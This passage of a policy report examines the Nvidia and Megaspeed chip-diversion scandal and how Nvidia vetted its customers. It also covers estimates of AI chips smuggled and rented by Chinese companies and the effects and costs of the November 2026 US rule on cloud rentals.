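Huang also acknowledged a conflict of interest. He had a relationship with Alice Huang from late 2024 to early 2026 and told neither Nvidia's board nor the government. She was a Megaspeed executive until August 2025, so the relationship overlapped with both Megaspeed's largest purchases and the no-sell decision. No public evidence shows that the relationship affected a sale, but if the board had known, it could have kept him out of decisions about Megaspeed.

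The hearings also raised doubts about who was responsible for vetting customers. Huang reportedly told House members that Teter was "really in charge" of compliance, but Representative Gregory Meeks said Teter told them that nobody really was (Engadget, *US lawmakers say NVIDIA lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang's testimony*). Teter also didn't know of any checks on H200 chips after Nvidia shipped them to China. Nvidia has since created a chief compliance officer position.

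The next table shows what is known about the main questions as of early December 2026.

| Question | Established | Alleged | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Megaspeed send chips to China? | It imported far more Blackwell GPUs than Nvidia's staff saw in its data centers | US officials suspect that it did | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia says it has found no proof |
| Was it really a Chinese company? | It came from a Chinese group, and its registered owner is a Singapore company | Its true owners may have ties to China | Nvidia said it had no Chinese shareholders |
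| Did it serve Chinese companies? | Its records include large contracts with an Alibaba subsidiary | BIS fears that the subsidiary could help divert chips | Alibaba says the subsidiary never diverted any unlawfully |
| Did Nvidia knowingly allow diversion? | Huang knew of the US investigation in 2024 | A House committee chairman accuses him of "wilful blindness" | Huang says it never did |

### Does a seller profit from not knowing?

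After the scandal broke, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client. The concern is that a chip maker keeps the profit from a sale even if the buyer later smuggles the chips. Inspections cost money, and the chip maker loses a customer if they find a problem. The findings can also make the next sale illegal, because liability often depends on what the seller knew.

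A seller that cared only about money would refuse a suspicious customer if:

chance of punishment × cost of punishment > profit from the customer

At Nvidia's recent gross margin of 75%, sales of $4.6 billion would bring in about $3.45 billion in gross profit, though server makers took part of that sum. If the chance of punishment were 5%, the punishment would have to cost Nvidia more than $69 billion to outweigh the profit.

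This probably overstates the temptation. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell them to somebody else, so it loses little by refusing one buyer. Scandals can also cost more than fines. Nvidia's market value has fallen by more than a trillion dollars from its 2026 high, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*, although fears of an AI bubble explain some of that. But a regional sales team may still be tempted if it gets no credit for chips that go to another region.

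Export law doesn't excuse a company for consciously disregarding facts it knows. But prosecutors still have to show what its employees were aware of, which is harder if nobody asked questions or wrote down the answers.

### The customer's customer's customer

Huang replies that chips are diverted after being resold several times. Nvidia requires its direct customers to follow export rules but can see little of later buyers, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. In his opening statement, Huang added that no company could stop smuggling alone, according to Sözcü's *Çip kaçakçılığından evlilik dışı ilişkiye! Nvidia CEO'su 11 saat sorgulandı*.

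The argument that a chip maker can't trace every chip is convincing for small purchases. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had obtained at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months, for a total of $1.7 million. The chips were bundled into larger contracts and came through companies without credentials, so Nvidia could hardly have traced each of them.

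Megaspeed, by contrast, was Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia and reportedly an official partner. Nvidia had examined Megaspeed's ownership and visited its sites, and Nvidia's chief executive knew one of its leaders. Megaspeed got its hardware through other companies, but Nvidia knew where much of it was going.

### What each check could have found

Nvidia's check seems to have established who owned Megaspeed's shares on paper but not who ran the company. Corporate filings no longer listed Alice Huang as managing director after November 2023, yet US agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025. Singapore's government has since said she was one of the company's main controllers, according to HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*. Police gave her a stern warning for knowingly playing down her role, but found too little evidence that she had made false statements about server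 purchases. Nvidia could have noticed the discrepancy by checking whether the filings listed the person it was dealing with.

Megaspeed's accounts would have shown that it couldn't pay for its orders on its own. Asking where the money came from might have led Nvidia to Apex. Nvidia would then have learned that a Chinese company was paying for much of the hardware, though that wouldn't have proved a violation.

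**Electricity.** At 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, the figure used earlier for a working cluster, 136,000 GPUs need about 204 megawatts. One Malaysian landlord took back 68.4 megawatts from Megaspeed in early 2026, and another was renting 18 megawatts to Speedmatrix. The combined 86.4 megawatts could power about 58,000 GPUs. Megaspeed may have had space elsewhere, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling, but Nvidia could have asked for a list of the sites housing the other 78,000.

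**A random sample.** If all the GPUs came in eight-GPU servers, Megaspeed had about 17,000 servers. An inspector doesn't have to open every box. The inspector can choose serial numbers at random from the sales records and ask to see those machines. If a share s of the servers is missing, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If 10% of the servers are missing, a sample of 30 will include at least one missing server 96% of the time. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs to sample about 300 for a similar chance. Sampling works only if the inspector chooses the servers, because a customer that chooses them can hide any number of missing chips. Nvidia was therefore right to treat Megaspeed's reluctance as a warning.

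Fleet Intelligence would have been less useful, because a GPU in a sealed box can't send data. But with a list of GPUs that had never connected, inspectors would have known which boxes to ask for.

### Who else could do the vetting?

Each of the alternatives is stronger than a chip maker in some ways and weaker in others.

| Who or what | Information | Incentive | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Sales records, support contacts and site visits | Loses a sale by refusing, but fears scandal | Large, if management gives compliance enough staff and authority |
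| Government inspectors | Company records, intelligence and customs data | No sales to lose, but other political aims | Limited, and they need the host country's help |
| Independent auditors | Whatever the contract lets them see | Depends on who hires and pays them | Could grow with demand |
| Licensing of data centers | Documents from the applicant before delivery | The operator has to satisfy the government to get chips | Applications may pile up |
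| Liability for sellers | What the sellers know or can find out | Makes ignorance expensive | Needs fewer inspectors, but cases take years |

**Government inspectors** were the first to report unopened boxes at Megaspeed. But their next known visit came nine months later, and the blacklisting took 26 months. Bessent said four agencies had wanted Megaspeed blacklisted for months and that the decision belonged to the Commerce Department. The department hasn't explained the delay.

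Diplomacy may also influence such decisions. The United States held off blacklisting more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to Khaleej Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Even if government inspectors have no sales to protect, their government may have other reasons to delay action.

They also depend on other countries. Singapore says it doesn't enforce foreign export controls, though it acts against fraud under its own laws. Cooperation can produce evidence that a chip maker couldn't get. For example, Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local unit at the request of the US in early 2026 and found unused racks but no Nvidia GPUs, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*.

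Independent auditors could visit more often, but an auditor chosen by the data center has a reason to keep its client happy. BIS could reduce this problem by assigning the auditor and making the data center pay. The auditor would also need the chip maker's serial numbers to do more than count the hardware.

**Licensing** puts the burden of proof on the buyer. Under the November 2026 rule, a company like Megaspeed needs a license for chips going to Malaysia even if its Singaporean ownership is genuine. The government could refuse the license until the applicant explained who controlled it, who was paying and where the chips would go. But this depends on the applicant's answers being true, so someone still has to inspect the site afterwards, as the Validated End User programs allowed.

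**Liability** has fallen mostly on individuals so far. The Commerce and Justice departments say they have charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations. The accused in the $2.5 billion Supermicro case include Yih-Shyan Liaw, a cofounder of the company, according to Fortune (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

Heavier penalties for companies would change the calculation above, but they could also make sellers refuse every small or unfamiliar cloud provider, including honest ones. Lower penalties for sellers that investigate and promptly report problems would give them a reason to look for problems.

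Landlords and banks can help too, because they know how much power a tenant uses and who is paying. In Megaspeed's case, the landlords acted late. One removed it after the US investigation had begun, and the other, DayOne, started cutting ties with Speedmatrix only after the blacklisting. Almost a year earlier, Bloomberg's reporters had used customs records compiled by a commercial data company to compare Megaspeed's imports with its known data centers.

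## Do the access controls work, and what do they cost?

US controls have probably made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese AI developers, but they haven't kept restricted chips out of China. By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought in chips equivalent to several hundred thousand H100s. Chinese companies apparently rented even more computing power abroad, mostly legally. The November 2026 rule targets those rentals, and as of early December its effects are only starting to appear. Data center operators in Southeast Asia bear much of the cost, and Chinese chip makers gain customers.

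### How many chips did smugglers bring in?

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that come to light. In the best-known early attempt, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of around 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year.

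C4ADS counts only the chips that appear in documents. Besides the 56 chips in university contracts, it found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy about 400 chips at $34,000 each. They are good evidence of the routes but not of the total, which C4ADS thinks is almost certainly larger.

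The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which approaches the total from both ends of the trade. On the export side, Epoch AI lists publicly alleged cases involving about 282,000 H100 equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90% of these. It then allows for chips that never reached China and for smuggling that nobody detected. In simplified form:

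smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China / share of smuggling detected

If half of the alleged chips reached China and the allegations cover a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 564,000. Epoch AI's median for this side is about 530,000. The total would be 176,000 if the allegations covered 80% of smuggling, and 1.4 million if they covered 10%. This share, the detection rate, is largely a guess, based partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud.

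On the Chinese side, Epoch AI estimates about 700,000 by multiplying the likely number of sellers by the volume each might handle, then adding an allowance for buyers that arrange their own smuggling. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published the same month by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives a lower total.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
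| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, both sides combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates aren't independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI adapted CNAS's method for the Chinese side. A single new case can also change the result a lot. After news of the Supermicro prosecution, ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. The estimates are good enough to show that smuggling was large, but not whether it rose or fell from one quarter to the next.

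Epoch AI's median is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's.

### What black-market prices show

Prices give a better idea of how hard smuggling has become. If smugglers could bring in chips easily, competition would keep the Chinese price close to the American one. The next table compares prices for a server with eight B300 chips. The first two rows come from The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, and the third comes from Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), which repeats a South China Morning Post report based on three resellers.

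| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Chinese premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About $570,000 | About $500,000 | 14% |
| April 2026 | About $1 million | About $550,000 | 82% |
| Late November 2026 | About $3 million | $770,000 to $1.2 million | 150% to 290% |

In late 2025, a Chinese buyer paid only a small premium for a chip that no one could legally ship to China. Traders told Reuters that prices jumped after the United States prosecuted a Supermicro cofounder in March 2026, which suggests that the prosecution disrupted supply. Demand was also growing quickly, so enforcement doesn't explain the whole premium.

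The November rule can't explain most of it either. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that the price was already $2.8 million in October. According to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, traders also began stockpiling before BIS announced the rule, because they expected the scandal around Nvidia to bring a crackdown.

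### How much did Chinese companies rent?

In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated the computing power available to Chinese companies from every source.

| Source | H100 equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 32% |
| Rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 36% |

The rental figure is the least certain of the four. ChinaTalk combined estimates for known clusters with an allowance for undiscovered ones and got a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, instead set an upper limit of about 9 million H100 equivalents, the amount commercially available to rent worldwide, and a lower limit of about 670,000, the amount news reports traced to Chinese renters. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit.

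By November, ChinaTalk had a new model, described in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, that put rentals at about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. That is a fifth of all the computing power available to Chinese companies, but a third of what is suitable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters. The rental share of the total fell from 36% to a fifth because ChinaTalk's estimate of the total grew much faster than its estimate of rentals.

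Individual deals often far exceeded the November rule's threshold of about 334 B200s. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s, about 45 times the threshold, through a Japanese cloud provider. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used around 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

Official refusals still limited how much computing power Chinese companies could use. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200 chips for their own data centers in Southeast Asia, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. ChinaTalk notes that approval would have added about as much computing power as Chinese companies were already renting.

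### Is Nvidia's share of China's market zero or 34%?

Jensen Huang has described Nvidia's share of the Chinese market as "practically zero". The research firm IDC put it at 34% for the first half of 2026, or 678,000 of about 2 million accelerators, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026).

Both figures could be right if they cover different products. Huang may mean the advanced data center chips that the controls restrict. IDC didn't say which Nvidia products it counted or whether it included smuggled ones. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies have bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026. These cards could make up a large part of IDC's count. Huang also opposes the controls, so he has a reason to emphasize how much business Nvidia has lost.

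A company's share of units sold can also differ greatly from its share of revenue. Suppose Nvidia sold 34 cards at $5,000 each and its rivals sold 66 chips at $20,000 each. Nvidia would have 34% of the units but only 11% of the revenue.

IDC's figures are more useful for the trend. Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. US controls are only part of the reason, because Beijing also requires Chinese companies to seek approval to import Nvidia chips that American rules allow.

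### The first weeks of the November rule

The hourly rent for a B300 fell about 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The figures come from Liquid Compute, a startup building an exchange for AI computing capacity. Its chief executive, Ronit Jain, said that Asian neoclouds that had relied on Chinese customers were trying to sell their spare capacity in the United States. Sellers were seeking new buyers for GPUs that included thousands of B300s, according to Leon in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*.

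One reseller said B300 rents in China had risen nearly 10% since mid-November. If the rule is pushing chips from Chinese customers to everyone else, rents should rise in China and fall elsewhere. A general loss of interest in AI would more likely lower rents in both places. But this comparison relies on one index and one reseller.

Other evidence points to causes that predate the rule. Jain said B300 rents were already falling in October. AI shares also fell sharply in the weeks before BIS announced the rule, and Singh notes that investors were questioning whether the AI boom could last. AI startups that expect to raise less money may rent fewer GPUs, and neoclouds with large debts may cut prices to keep their chips in use. Even after rents fell, a B300 cost 58% more to rent than it had a year earlier.

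A few weeks of prices mostly reflect what companies expect. Because existing rentals don't need a license until February 17, 2027, many Chinese tenants may still have been using their chips when rents fell. If providers expect licenses to be rare, they will look for new customers now. If BIS then approves most applications, some of the drop in rents could reverse.

The investment bank Natixis lists several things that should give clearer evidence, including Malaysia's server imports, cancelled leases, license approvals and whether American cloud companies take over the space that Chinese tenants leave. Comparing rents in Malaysia and Texas would also help, because if the rule is the main cause, rents should fall first and furthest in Malaysia.

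### Who pays for the controls?

**Operators in Southeast Asia** have the most to lose. Natixis estimates that 32% of live data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. Many tenants are unknown, and the share would be 63% if all of them were Chinese. The share is above 45% in Malaysia and Thailand and about 15% in Singapore.

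Debt makes it hard for an operator to wait for new customers. Natixis cites a model in which a B200 cluster financed mostly by loans has to be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. If a provider rents out 90% of its hours and a third of those go to Chinese companies, losing those customers would cut its rate to 60%. Singapore's three largest banks face less danger, since data centers account for only about 3% to 5% of their lending.

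American cloud companies should gain because they are exempt from the new location-based license, and Natixis expects tenants to move to them. But some American investors will lose money. US private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest data center operators, and all four firms were considering sales in 2026. Buyers will probably pay less for a data center that depends on Chinese tenants.

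Compliance costs are harder to estimate. BIS expects the rule to add about 100 license applications a year, according to ChinaTalk. That isn't many, but BIS has been taking longer to process licenses, and one late decision can delay an entire data center. The customer checks affect far more companies. Tan warned in May that such checks could make Chinese hardware more attractive to foreign data centers. China has few chips to spare for export, so this is a bigger risk for later years than for 2027.

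**Nvidia** loses sales in China, although it can sell many of the same chips elsewhere while supply is short. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, about $4 billion, on buying and renting Nvidia chips in 2027. It is considering moving up to half of that spending to Chinese suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*.

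The US government may also lose intelligence if Chinese developers leave American clouds because, as Tan points out, its agencies may be learning about the developers through those clouds. People outside the government can't easily judge how much that information is worth.

### The case that the controls slow Chinese AI

The strongest evidence that the controls work is that Chinese developers are short of computing power and say so. Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot AI warned that losing its overseas capacity could stretch the time between major releases from six months to more than a year. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the November rule, "It sets everyone back in China." Companies sometimes exaggerate the harm regulations do to them, but an executive of a listed company has little reason to give investors unwarranted bad news.

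ChinaTalk has tried to estimate how long the rule would delay China in reaching a given amount of computing power, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. In its model, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by a little over a month for every 10 percentage points of Chinese rentals that the rule stops. Stopping half of them would delay China by more than five months.

The delay in what Chinese models can do would probably be shorter than this delay in computing power. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation, and copy methods others have already shown to work. They would still need chips to serve the finished models to customers.

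The rule's effect also depends heavily on how BIS applies its exception for recommendation systems. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centers in Johor, Malaysia, with likely Chinese tenants, gets 69% of its revenue from a single technology company, probably ByteDance. If BIS accepts that much of that company's computing work is recommending videos, the exception could cover a large part of China's rented capacity.

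### The case that they speed up substitution

Software written for Nvidia's chips needs extra work to run well on Huawei's, so a Chinese developer that can get Nvidia chips has a good reason to keep using them. If the supply is cut off, the developer has to do that work, and may then have less reason to return to Nvidia, even if the controls end.

Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips. IDC found that nine of the 11 Chinese chip makers it tracks increased their shipments in the first half of 2026. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes China's adaptations to the controls as "increasingly durable".

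But Beijing was also promoting Chinese chips, so some of Huawei's growth would have happened without American controls. In 2026, for example, Chinese customs held up imports of Nvidia chips that both governments had approved, which helped triple the price of five-year-old A100 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

The two arguments differ mainly on what limits Chinese chip production. If the limit is a lack of customers, the controls help Chinese production by sending customers to Huawei. If the limit is factory capacity, extra orders mainly lengthen the wait for chips. For now, the limit seems to be capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese chip companies can supply up to 3.5 million chips in 2026, while demand is well above 5 million. About a million of the chips supplied come from factories abroad, which the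 November rule also makes harder to use. TSMC has already suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers.

Chinese cloud providers also expect their total AI investment to grow more slowly, which wouldn't happen if they could replace every Nvidia chip with a Chinese one. In the longer run, sales to guaranteed customers could help Chinese chipmakers pay for better designs and new factories. The controls could therefore slow Chinese AI for several years and still leave Nvidia with a stronger competitor.

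Tan argues that the United States can cut off rentals only once, and that doing so early gives up a threat that might have been more valuable later. Supporters of the controls reply that the threat was losing value anyway as China relied less on American hardware. They also expect US export licenses to become a stronger bargaining tool once Chinese companies can't rent the same chips elsewhere.

### How other governments have responded

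Malaysia introduced its own permits before the United States restricted rentals. Since July 2025, companies have needed a Malaysian permit to export high-performance American AI chips or send them through the country. The permits help against smuggling but don't cover rentals, which have brought Malaysia a great deal of investment.

Singapore relies on its fraud laws. In February 2025 it charged three men with misleading suppliers about who would receive servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Both countries have since looked more closely at shipments of AI hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*. They also want to keep doing business with both Washington and Beijing, so they have reason to act against smugglers while leaving lawful Chinese customers alone.

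Gulf governments have instead negotiated for access. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved exports to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, provided the companies met security and reporting requirements. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or about 119,000 H100s by the conversion used earlier.

On November 17, 2026, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead with the new rule, but didn't say what they would be, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The obvious option is restricting exports of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets, because China makes 93% of the world's magnets. China did this in 2025 after the United States extended export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and both governments then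 suspended their measures. The Chinese suspension ends on January 10, 2027.

China is also preparing controls on its own AI technology. On October 16, a month before the American rule, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 technologies, including some for models, AI agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas. It exempts technology already open source and doesn't restrict foreigners' use of Chinese models through a website or app. If both sets of rules apply, a Chinese company that wants to run a restricted model on a large rented cluster in Malaysia may need China's permission to send the model there, and the data center needs an American license to serve the company.
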